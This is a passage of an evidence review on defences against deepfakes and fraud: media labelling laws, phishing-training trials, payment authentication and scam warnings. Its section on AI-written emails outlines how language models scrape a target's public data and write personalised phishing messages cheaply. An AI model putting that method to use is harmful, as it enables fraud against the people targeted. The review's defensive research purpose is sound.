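Laws can also require labels on AI-made material. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) tested such labels in two preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some posts had no label, and others had one of several labels.

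On average, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The second figure means that the average person who saw a label was more sceptical than about 60% of those who did not. The size of the effect depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, a label that said only "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14, while one that said "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, the largest reduction (0.34) came from a label that said the image was AI-generated and could mislead people.

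Labels had less effect on sharing. Across all labels, people's stated willingness to share fell by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, and labels that mentioned only AI tended to have little effect. People share things for reasons other than believing them, as the experiments on image lessons also showed. Labels could affect actual sharing differently.

The weak effect of "AI-generated" makes sense, because the phrase describes how someone made a picture, not whether its message is true. A charity may use an AI image to illustrate an accurate statistic, and people can also support false claims with real photographs from a different war. Readers have to know this to use the label well, and many seem not to. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But the labels also made people more receptive to false claims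 illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims that carried a labelled AI image. Labelling laws therefore depend on some AI literacy, and a lesson on what a label means might make them work better, though none of these experiments tested one.

Explaining a labelling policy may not correct every misreading. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), unlabelled items gain credibility, as Mitchell warned, even after researchers explain the policy to participants. This implied truth effect becomes a larger problem as more fakes go unlabelled.

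Labels also do little to reduce a message's persuasiveness when its merit doesn't depend on who made it. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported an experiment in which 92% of participants believed a label saying who or what had written a political message, yet the label did not make the message less persuasive. That response may be reasonable, because an argument for a policy can be good or bad regardless of its author. A video offered as proof of a bribe, however, is worthless as evidence if it is fabricated.

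### Who must mark what in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the best-known labelling duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how they pass from one party to the next. For a deepfake video, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the AI system under its own name, must build in a machine-readable mark that lets software detect the output as AI-made. This applies to companies outside the EU if they sell there, and to free tools as well as paid ones. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt.
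2. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that uses the system, must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated or manipulated. The notice must be clear and must appear no later than the first time someone sees the video. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers and have no such duty.
3. A platform that only carries the video has no duty under Article 50. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

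Article 50 also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a notice too, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A voluntary Code of Practice offers deployers free icons. According to Agence Europe, these include one for deepfakes and another for material that AI has partly altered.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act kept this date but gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks (law firm Paul, Weiss, 2026). That deadline has only just passed, so nobody can yet say what the full set of duties achieves. PPC Land (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of turnover.

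Suppose a party's campaign team uses an image generator to make a video of an opponent. The generator's supplier must mark the file, and the team must label the video. A supporter who then downloads the video, crops out the label and posts it from a private account may fall under the personal-use exemption. The supplier's invisible mark may still be there, but Article 50 does not require the platform to look for it.

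Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills this gap. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to elections and public debate, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. Platforms are expected, but not directly required, to use these labels.

China's Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, place a firmer duty on platforms. AI services must add both visible labels and hidden marks, and users must declare AI-made material when they post it. Platforms must check files for the hidden mark and add a visible notice when they find one. If there is no mark but the uploader declares the material, or the platform detects signs of AI, the notice says that the material may be AI-made. In the example above, the supporter would have to declare the material and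 the platform would have to check it. Because platforms must also label material they only suspect is AI-made, they are more likely to mislabel genuine videos.

### Missing labels

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026, a few weeks after most of Article 50 took effect, and examined 500 of them by hand. Among posts found by searching for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) carried a label from the platform's own labelling system. Across all the deepfakes in the sample with view counts, the median was 160,000 views.

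The researchers also made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to the platforms, which labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

Fifteen of the 17 files contained a machine-readable AI mark that free tools could detect, so the platforms missed many marks they could have found. They also stripped most marks while processing the uploads, so someone who downloads a video from one site and posts it on another may pass on a file with fewer marks. Viewers may not see the labels that do exist, because Instagram and YouTube put some of them only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

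These rates are higher than in an earlier upload test cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads. The AI Act may have contributed to the improvement, but the two tests used different tools, and YouTube had introduced a new detection system in May. The 33% figure is also rough because it comes from 43 posts, and the researchers could count only the deepfakes they recognised, so they may have missed the most convincing ones.

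Combining this audit with the experiments gives a very rough estimate of how much labels help. If every label worked as well as the specific warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, each would remove about three fifths of a video's effect. Labelling a third of deepfakes would then reduce their total effect by about a fifth. This estimate combines separate studies of different videos and people. It is probably optimistic, because a small label on a phone screen is easier to miss than a warning that fills the page before the video starts, and the implied truth effect might make the unlabelled two thirds more convincing.

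The labelled third is also unlikely to include the worst cases. A campaign that wants voters to believe a fake bribe is real has good reason to omit the label, and can remove the hidden mark or choose a tool that never adds one. *Unspectacular Feed* classes self-declared labels as signals whose reliability depends on social enforcement, and enforcement is weakest against anonymous or foreign accounts. Labels therefore work best on material that was not meant to deceive.

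One answer is to mark genuine material instead. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told The American Prospect (2026) that campaigns should watermark their authentic videos, images and press releases. Honest campaigns have a motive to do this, but no motive to label a deceptive fake. Watermarking protects official statements fairly well, but it could not have helped John Carter, because nobody expects a secret recording from a bar to carry the politician's own watermark.

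### The free-speech objection

Stronger laws ban deceptive political deepfakes or require platforms to block them. A problem with these laws is that many political deepfakes are jokes or commentary. In an analysis for Tech Policy Press, researchers who studied a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University found that most were not meant to mislead viewers. Some were absurd satire, and others promoted a cause or flattered a candidate.

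In 2024 California passed two laws against deceptive election content. AB 2839 prohibited knowingly or recklessly spreading materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote, with an exception for labelled satire. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had published a parody campaign advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued the state in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

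In October 2024 the federal judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839. He accepted that California had an interest in protecting elections but found the law far too broad, because it also covered humour and ordinary political criticism. The label it required on satire was so large that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. AB 2839 violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling on AB 2655 is a particular obstacle to American rules on platforms, because a state cannot avoid Section 230 just by defining deepfakes more narrowly.

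California's legislators argued in AB 2839 itself that anyone can now fake a picture of a candidate taking a bribe in a few clicks, and that voters will not know which images and recordings to trust. They limited the law to people who knew the material was false or were reckless about whether it was. Article 50 of the EU AI Act is milder. It doesn't ban political deepfakes, and for satire and art it requires only a notice that doesn't spoil the work.

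Mendez considered counter-speech, meaning replies and corrections, a less restrictive remedy than a ban. Whether it is adequate depends partly on how well corrections repair the damage, and the experimental results conflict. Dan's fact-checks repaired most or all of the damage to a politician, while those in the American and Dutch experiment did not. Every fact-check in both experiments reached its reader, but during a campaign many people would see the fake and never see the correction.

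## Phishing training at a Californian hospital group

Phishing is fraud by deceptive message, such as an email that seems to come from a colleague, a bank or the IT department and asks the reader to click a link. The linked page collects a password or installs malicious software. Researchers have tested anti-phishing training on employees during their normal working day, which gives better evidence of behaviour than the surveys about images and political videos.

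Two kinds of training are common. In yearly security training, staff work through a compulsory online course of videos and quizzes. In embedded training, the employer sends staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that reveals the test and explains how to spot such an email. Embedded training is based on the idea that people learn best straight after a mistake.

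### The trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group. Over eight months in 2023, more than 19,500 employees each received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The hospital group assigned them by chance to a control group or to one of four lessons, with roughly 3,950 people in each:

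- Control: a click led to an error page that did not mention phishing.
- General page: a page of tips on avoiding phishing.
- General exercise: an example email with questions to answer about it.
- Tailored page: the tips, rewritten around the email the person had just clicked, with the warning signs in red.
- Tailored exercise: questions about that same email.

Every employee also had to take the yearly course, on a date that depended on when they had joined, so in any month some had just finished it and others had taken it almost a year before. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken the course and whether they clicked. If anything, the odds of clicking fell slightly with time, by 0.2% for each extra month since the course. This comparison had no untrained group, so it would miss a benefit that lasted all year. But earlier studies suggest that what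 people learn from such courses fades within one to five months, in which case recent trainees should have clicked less often.

Embedded training slightly reduced clicking. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the people assigned to a lesson, a difference of 1.7 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates. A statistical model that allowed for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures estimated that training cut the odds of clicking (the number who click divided by the number who don't) by 9.5%. The relative cut in the click rate is slightly smaller. UC San Diego's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, gave the reduction as "2%", which is the difference in percentage points, rounded up. A reader could easily mistake it for the relative effect.

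The results for individual emails show how far the two measures can diverge. The differences below come from unrounded figures.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, average of the four lesson groups | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% | 2.3 | 67% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% | none | none |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% | 3.0 | 26% |
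| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% | 2.1 | 10% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% | 2.9 | 10% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.3 | 1% |

The lessons prevented slightly more clicks on the dress code email than on the login email (about 29 per 1,000 recipients against 23), even though the relative fall was much smaller (10% against 67%). An employer also needs to know how many clicks remain, which was about 271 per 1,000 for the dress code email and 11 for the login email.

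The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. Across all recipients, 1.8% clicked on the Outlook email and 30.8% on the one about vacation policy. That gap of 29 points is about 17 times the average effect of the training. Since the attacker chooses the email, a slightly more convincing story can cancel out the benefit of the training. An employer who sees the click rate fall from one year to the next may also just have sent easier tests. Ho and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the better results in earlier studies, which had no control group.

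In an organisation with 10,000 staff, the training's average effect would cut the number of people who click on a phishing email from about 1,380 to about 1,200. That hardly helps if an intruder needs only one working password. Over the eight months, 56% of the employees clicked at least once, and hundreds of them fell for the eighth email after avoiding the first seven.

### Why the lessons did so little

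Embedded training reaches only the people who click. In a typical month that was about 10% of staff, so the other 90% got no training that month, although many of them would click later.

Most employees who reached a lesson ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the lesson, between 37% and 51% were recorded as lasting zero seconds, though some of these readings may be errors caused by software that blocks scripts. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions. They more likely closed the page because they had work to do than because they had grown tired of the lessons, since they completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of repeat ones.

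The most hopeful result was that, among people assigned to the interactive lessons, the few who had completed one were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had not. But although the hospital group assigned the lessons at random, employees chose whether to finish them. Those who finished may simply be more careful, and might have clicked less anyway.

Ho and colleagues reply that if completion merely identified careful people, those who completed the pages of tips should also have done better, and they did not. This is a reasonable argument, but finishing an exercise requires answering every question, which takes more care than clicking a button at the bottom of a page of tips. People who finished exercises may therefore have been more careful than people who finished pages. Comparing everyone randomly assigned an exercise with everyone randomly assigned a page avoids this problem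 and shows almost no difference, with about 12% of each group clicking on a phishing link. However, employees finished so few of the exercises that even a real benefit would barely show in the average.

The trial is also limited to one employer, and it counts clicks, although some people who click would stop before typing a password. An unexplained error page may have made some of the control group suspicious, which would hide part of the training's effect.

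### Other workplace trials

An earlier trial had a worse result. In *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a voluntary lesson if they fell for one. This group went on to click 3,593 times, 16% more than the 3,087 clicks in the group with no lesson. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 27% more often. One possible reason is that employees thought the lesson page came from a company system that had caught a real attack and would catch the next one. Lain and colleagues limit their conclusion to this way of delivering lessons, but it was a common one, and the material came from a specialist firm.

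The same trial tested warnings at the top of the email. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times. An equally large group that saw a short note saying the email looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, a fall of 64%. A longer note that gave reasons was not significantly better than the short one. A warning reaches everyone as they decide whether to click, and nobody has to remember it. But the company put a warning on every simulated phishing email it sent to these groups, whereas a real filter has to detect a phishing email first.

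A later trial by some of the same researchers had more favourable results for training. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues report on 4,554 employees who received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Among employees who had already failed a test and could still fail another, 0.7% of those given an immediate lesson entered their details on all three fake websites, compared with 7.9% of the control group. That is about one person out of 151 compared with ten out of 127, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain. Five other groups, whose lessons came with rewards, deterrents or a day's delay, also did better than the control group, at between 0% and 3.9%, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance.

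The lesson's content doesn't seem to have produced the gain. After each failure, another group got an email warning of consequences instead of a lesson, and 1.5% of them failed all three tests. They also clicked on all three emails less often than the group with lessons. Making the most susceptible employees take the training added no measurable benefit. In interviews, almost all who remembered the training page admitted they had not read it, and some who had read it said they already knew the rules. The researchers conclude that the training works as a reminder to pay attention. If so, an employer could get most of the benefit from an occasional email, though the trial was too short to show how long a reminder's effect lasts.

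Some lessons may still be worse than others. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied records of 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised a person's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lesson pages that explained how the email played on emotions or mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report such emails, largely removed the increase. This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. They also had to adjust statistically for the fact that some people click more than others.

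Teaching staff to report phishing may be more useful than teaching them never to click. In the 15-month trial, employees who used a reporting button could expose a new campaign within minutes of its launch. That gives the IT department time to block the email for everyone else, even if most people don't recognize it as phishing.

### Emails that AI writes

Ho and colleagues used stock emails from a training company, which went out unchanged to thousands of people. AI makes it cheap to write a different one for each target. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested this on 7,741 university staff. Their program worked in three steps:

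1. It searched the web for the person's email address and downloaded the first five results.
2. Language models picked out the facts about that person and wrote a short profile.
3. Another model chose a plausible sender and wrote an email to fit the profile.

Of the people who received these emails, 10.0% clicked. Generic emails had much lower click rates, whether AI (3.7%) or a person (4.1%) wrote them, so the gain came from personalisation, not better prose. Emails that people personalised by hand had the highest click rate, 24.2%, but the researchers sent only 100 of them and needed nearly 12 hours to write them. The program took about 45 seconds and cost $0.03 per email.

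The gap between 10.0% and 3.7% probably overstates the effect of personalisation. Only people with some public information online could get a personalised email, while the generic ones also went to people without any. Among staff with a little public information, 12.7% clicked on the personalised AI emails and 7.6% on the generic AI ones. This 5-point difference is still about three times the average gain from training in the Californian trial, although the two studies involved different staff and emails.

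Czybik and colleagues used small, free models that run on a single chip, and they regard their result as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Much stronger models now exist. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with 101 participants. Fully automated personalised emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. Each group had about 25 people, so the AI and the experts may have tied by chance.

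Neither experiment shows whether training helps against such emails. The university had sent all its staff links to training material a week beforehand, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Any warning would depend on the university's email filters, which flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails.

### Rules on authentication

Ho and colleagues suggest that employers would get better value from two technical measures than from lessons. Both can help even if some people will always click. A password manager that fills in a password only at the correct web address will leave the box empty on a fake site, even if the employee is fooled. Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful by requiring something else as well, ideally a physical key. The trial did not test either measure.

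Since 2020, EU rules have required a version of the second, called strong customer authentication, for most electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval code is also tied to the amount and the recipient, so a thief cannot use it to send a different sum to someone else. The rules bind intermediaries, in this case banks and payment firms, whether or not the fraudster used AI.

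According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), card payments made without strong authentication in 2024 had twice the fraud rate of those made with it when both sides of the payment were in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). When the recipient's payment firm was outside the area, the fraud rate without strong authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

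The halving of fraud associated with strong authentication is hard to compare with the 9.5% cut in clicks from training. One result concerns money stolen through cards and the other concerns clicks by hospital staff. More importantly, payments were not randomly assigned to strong authentication. The rules exempt many payments, including small contactless ones and online ones that a bank judges to be low-risk, so authenticated and unauthenticated payments already differ in other ways. Exempting safe payments would make authentication look less effective than it is. But some unauthenticated payments are unusually risky, such as online ones that fall outside the rules altogether, and these would make it look more effective.

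Comparing fraud rates with and without strong authentication can be misleading. For bank transfers, the rate was higher with strong authentication than without it. The EBA and ECB attribute this to which transfers banks authenticate, rather than to a failure of authentication. Banks apply it to larger and riskier transfers, while the exempt ones include transfers between a customer's own accounts, which give a fraudster little opportunity. The explanation is convincing, but the same kind of selection also affects the card figures.

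The fraud rate for card payments to recipients outside the area, where the law does not require strong authentication, was also about 17 times the rate for domestic payments. Authentication cannot explain all of that gap, because foreign payments had much higher fraud rates even when the customer authenticated. Comparing fraud before and after 2020 would help, but full data for the area begin only in 2022. The EBA (2025) nevertheless concluded in a press release that the requirement has helped reduce fraud. This is probably true for cards, but the data cannot show how large the reduction was.

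Authentication also stops a thief who has someone's password but not one who persuades the customer to approve the payment, and fraudsters increasingly use this gap. Fraudulent bank transfers rose by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion, and the share of that value that involved manipulating the payer rose from 65% to 74%. These figures imply that losses to manipulation grew from about €1.3 billion to about €1.85 billion, while other transfer fraud hardly changed. This is consistent with the rule pushing fraudsters towards manipulation, although such scams might have grown without it.

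Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% of the losses from card fraud. A second login step cannot protect people who approve the payment themselves, so they depend on recognising the scam in time or on a rule like Britain's that makes the bank repay them.

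## Warning people about fraud: lessons in the United States and a bank's message in Denmark

When fraudsters persuade people to send them money, the victim's judgement is often the last safeguard. Banks, police forces and regulators try to improve that judgement with lessons, leaflets and warnings. An American experiment gives some of the strongest evidence that such teaching works, but a Danish study of recorded fraud found no benefit.

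### Three minutes on investment fraud

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested a short lesson on a representative panel of American adults. In May 2019 they invited 2,600 panel members, of whom 1,976 took part. They assigned each person by chance to a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or no lesson. The lesson described five tactics of investment fraudsters:

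- promising enormous returns
- posing as a qualified expert
- claiming that many similar people have already invested
- making the offer seem scarce or urgent
- giving a freebie or discount so that the target feels obliged.

Everyone then saw three investment offers in random order. The researchers had adapted two from real fraudulent pitches and copied the third word for word from a large brokerage firm. Participants rated how likely they would be to invest if they had the money, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Three months later, half of those who had taken a lesson, again chosen at random, got a reminder in the other format, so people who had seen the video now got the text. At six months, 1,780 participants rated the same offers and three new ones.

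| Group | Fraudulent offers, same day | Legitimate offer, same day | Fraudulent offers, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Text | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Video | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Either lesson plus reminder | – | – | 5.2 |

People who had no lesson slightly preferred the fraudulent offers to the legitimate one. The lessons cut interest in the fraudulent offers by about 40% on the day people took them. Interest in the legitimate offer also fell, by 12% after the text and 7% after the video, and chance does not easily explain either fall. So the lessons made people slightly warier of investing in general, but much warier of fraud.

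Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had disappeared. People who had also received the reminder were still 9.5% less interested in the fraudulent offers than the control group, about a quarter of the original effect. By then, no group's interest in the legitimate offers differed significantly from the control group's.

Some later summaries say the effect lasted three months and others say six. Both describe the same result, which the researchers measured six months after the first lesson and three months after the reminder. They did not survey anyone three months after the first lesson, so the effect of a single lesson might also last three months. The reminded group may have done better only because its latest lesson was more recent.

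Even the reminded group rated the fraudulent offers above the legitimate ones, at 5.2 against 4.6. Nearly all the benefit of the reminder went to people with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability and financial knowledge. Among the third with the lowest cognitive scores, those who had read only the text thought a loss on the fraudulent offers was less likely than the control group did. Burke and colleagues argue that financially knowledgeable people are more likely to invest, so fraudsters may target them more often. This makes the uneven benefit somewhat less worrying for investment fraud, but it is much less reassuring about scams that can reach anyone with a phone.

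The experiment took place before AI could write a polished pitch for almost nothing. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a financial regulator, later tested AI-enhanced scams in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, a randomised trial with more than 2,000 Canadians. Participants divided an imaginary $10,000 among six offers in a simulated social media feed. They put 22% more into the AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. A short lesson beforehand reduced the share of money that went into scams by 5 percentage points, or 10%. A simulated browser plug-in that flagged offers as high-risk reduced it by 17 points, or 31%.

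Few experiments test both a lesson and a technical tool against the same fraud, as this trial did. It does not compare education with regulation, however, because no law required the tool. The researchers also chose what the simulated plug-in would flag, whereas a real one would miss some scams and flag some legitimate offers.

### A message to bank customers over 40

Both North American trials asked people what they would do with money, without requiring them to spend any. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) looked at actual fraud cases. In late September 2020, Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 5% of the national market, sent a warning to clients over 40 through its online banking portal. The bank warned that criminals were phoning customers and posing as the bank, the tax authorities or the police. It advised clients to hang up and call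 the bank if a caller asked for personal information or the code to NemID, the Danish login for banks and public services at the time.

The researchers collected data on 247 clients with a recorded fraud of more than 1,000 kroner (about €135) in the six months before or after the message. They added a random sample of 1,200 clients with no recorded fraud. Of the 247 cases, 149 were phone scams, the type the message described.

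The bank had not chosen recipients by chance, so the researchers used two quasi-experimental designs. The first, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in fraud among warned clients and subtracts the change among unwarned clients. If fraud would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, the remainder is the effect of the message. The simplest version of this calculation gives the following result:

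| Clients | Victims as a share of the sample, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 21.6% | 26.2% | up 4.6 points |
| Not warned | 6.6% | 8.6% | up 2.0 points |

(These shares are far above the bank's real fraud rate, because the sample includes all the known victims but only a small fraction of the other clients.)

Fraud rose by 2.6 points more among the warned clients, but chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers also found no significant effect in their main calculations, which adjusted for the missing clients.

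The second design, called regression discontinuity, uses the age limit. Clients of 39 and 41 are much alike, but the bank warned only the older ones, so a sudden drop in fraud at 40 would suggest that the message worked. There were too few victims close to 40 to compare only clients near that age, so Jensen and colleagues included everyone from 23 to 57, estimated how fraud changed with age on each side of the limit, and looked for a jump at 40. They also allowed for the roughly 9% of clients who should have received the message but did not, or who received it when they should not have. They found no significant jump, but this comparison included only 37 victims. It also applies only to people of about 40, and older clients were more often victims.

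The sample is too small to support Jensen and colleagues' conclusion that the message had little effect. The 2.6-point estimate has a standard error (how much it would typically vary by chance) of about 3.7 points, so the study could reliably have detected only a change of about 10 points or more. If the warned clients had followed the same trend as the others, about 24% of them would have been victims in the later sample. A 10-point fall, to 14%, would mean roughly half as many victims. The study would probably have missed the effect of a message that prevented one fraud in four, which would be a great success for a bank that can send it at almost no cost.

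The study counts only frauds that the bank knew about, so extra reports prompted by the message could hide part of any benefit. Jensen and colleagues argue that victims have strong reasons to report anyway, because they hope to get their money back. But they also cite a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand, with 282,000 flyers, that raised both awareness of fraud and the number of reports. Its evaluation gave little evidence on whether fraud itself fell.

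### Why the results differ

The American and Danish results may not conflict. Suppose the Danish message worked as well as the American lesson did on the first day and cut fraud by 40% among clients who read it. If half of all clients read it, fraud would fall by 20% overall, a drop the Danish study would probably have missed.

The researchers do not know how many clients read the bank's message, because they had no data on who opened it. Participants in the American experiment, by contrast, saw the lesson as part of a survey they had agreed to take. Even people who notice a warning may not apply it to themselves. Fraud victims interviewed for *Mental States* said they had taken a payment platform's warning for a general notice not meant for them.

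Timing also matters, because the American participants judged the offers minutes after the lesson, while a fraudster might have called a Danish client months after the message. If the message's effect faded as quickly as that of the single American lesson, its average effect over six months would be small. Jensen and colleagues also compared just the three months before and the three months after the message and again found no effect, but that comparison included only 134 victims.

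The two studies also measured different things. Someone who has just watched a video about fraud can guess what the next questions are for, and loses nothing by answering cautiously. A real fraudster can respond to doubts, apply pressure and call again.

According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, an experiment published by Scheibe and colleagues in 2014 involved 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as past fraud victims, and who had not agreed to take part. Volunteers from AARP, an American organisation for older people, phoned them. Some were warned about a particular scam, others were warned about a different one, and a control group talked about television.

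Two or four weeks later, a researcher rang with a fake offer. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, the caller said that the person qualified for a federal grant and that a company would help with the application for $279. People who agreed would receive a package with information and an invoice. Both warnings reduced the number who accepted without hesitation. A warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it had an effect only when the call came after two weeks. A warning about a different scam still had an effect after four weeks, but it mainly led more people to accept with some scepticism, and they would still have received the invoice.

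This is better evidence than a survey, because the participants thought the offer was real. It also complicates the usual advice to make warnings specific, since the specific warning produced firmer refusals but wore off sooner. The Danish message warned about callers who ask for a login code, a trick that was common among the bank's cases, so its result is hard to explain by vagueness alone. The larger difference may be that the American volunteers talked to people one at a time, which costs far more than a mass message.

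Leaflets seem to work less well than conversations. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), which a committee wrote for an advisory group of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes a small experiment with a leaflet about fake technical support. Two weeks later, people who had received it were no better at resisting a staged call. The researchers had also given them an ID holder with a second warning on it, but more than half still entered a number from the back of the ID when the caller asked them to.

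### Scams caught and genuine messages doubted

*Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) is an experiment in Kenya, where mobile money is widespread. It tested the kind of advice that banks and phone companies give their customers. The 1,000 participants read 12 real text messages, eight of them scams, and judged which were genuine. Halfway through, a random half of the participants read five tips, which took about a minute. The tips were to watch for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN or password.

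The tips raised the share of scams that people recognised by 8 percentage points, from 69%, but lowered the share of genuine messages they recognised by 9 points, from 71%. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, but people became more confident in their answers. Paying participants for correct answers made little difference, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

The tips did most of their harm when genuine messages looked like scams. Two of the four official messages contained a feature that the tips warned about, and people who had read the tips were more likely to reject those two. The American lesson may have done less damage to trust because an honest investment firm has less reason to promise enormous returns than a real bank has to send a shortened link. Kubilay and colleagues recommend that banks and phone companies stop using the features that they warn customers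 about. A regulator could require this, which would make the tips more accurate without further teaching.

The tips worked better for people with more education and more experience of digital finance, much as the American reminder did. Trained coders had found all the messages hard to classify, so the tips might work better on ordinary scams.

Longer lessons do not necessarily solve the problem. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 780 small business owners in Nigeria that tested lessons of up to 25 minutes. The lessons did not measurably improve participants' ability to tell fraudulent messages from genuine ones. The estimates were positive and grew with the length of the lesson, however, so a larger study might have found a gain. Participants knew more about fraud four weeks later, and they trusted digital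 finance more. They also became more confident in their judgement, which is a risk if that judgement is no better.

### Calling back and family passwords

Cloned voices make recognition even harder. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 short scam calls, half with human voices and half with AI voices. The listeners identified only 37.5% correctly, worse than guessing. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI voices also had. The recordings used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the exact score may reflect those four voices. The AI voices were also generic, whereas a clone of a relative's voice would have the advantage of sounding familiar.

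*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested that more dangerous case with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice, which appeared to come from the first person's number. The calls were highly persuasive. Participants saw no immediate defence except a codeword that family or friends agree on in advance.

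People don't have to judge the voice if they ask for a codeword or hang up and call the relative's usual number. Calling back works even when the fraudster has faked the number on the screen, because the new call goes to the real phone. The Danish bank's message recommended calling back when a caller claimed to be from the bank. Cámara Ríos (2026) reports in *Palabra segura contra deepfakes* that INTERPOL recommends a secret phrase for urgent requests for money.

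*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports interviews with older people in the north-eastern United States. Many already had codewords with their families or checked suspicious messages by contacting a relative directly. One dealt with an impostor by asking a question that only the family could answer.

The evidence that these procedures reduce losses is mostly indirect. Neither the voice-cloning experiment nor the interviews measured whether families with a codeword lose less money. The closest support comes from older studies in the FTC review. In a 2003 AARP study, people who had made their own plan for ending a telemarketing call were less responsive to a later fake offer. In another test, people who had learned about fraudsters' tactics and the value of waiting and checking were much less likely to engage with a fraudulent offer, though it is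 unclear whether the advice to wait helped.

Fear can defeat both procedures. The FTC review cites experiments suggesting that strong emotion makes it harder to recall earlier warnings. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* describes Jennifer DeStefano, an American mother whose callers used AI to imitate her daughter's voice and demanded a ransom. She believed them until she learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip. She later told a US Senate subcommittee that people have probably never interrupted a distraught loved one to check who they were. Practising the question at home might make it easier to ask. A fraudster can still claim that the relative is too badly hurt to speak, so the family would need to agree never to send money without the word.

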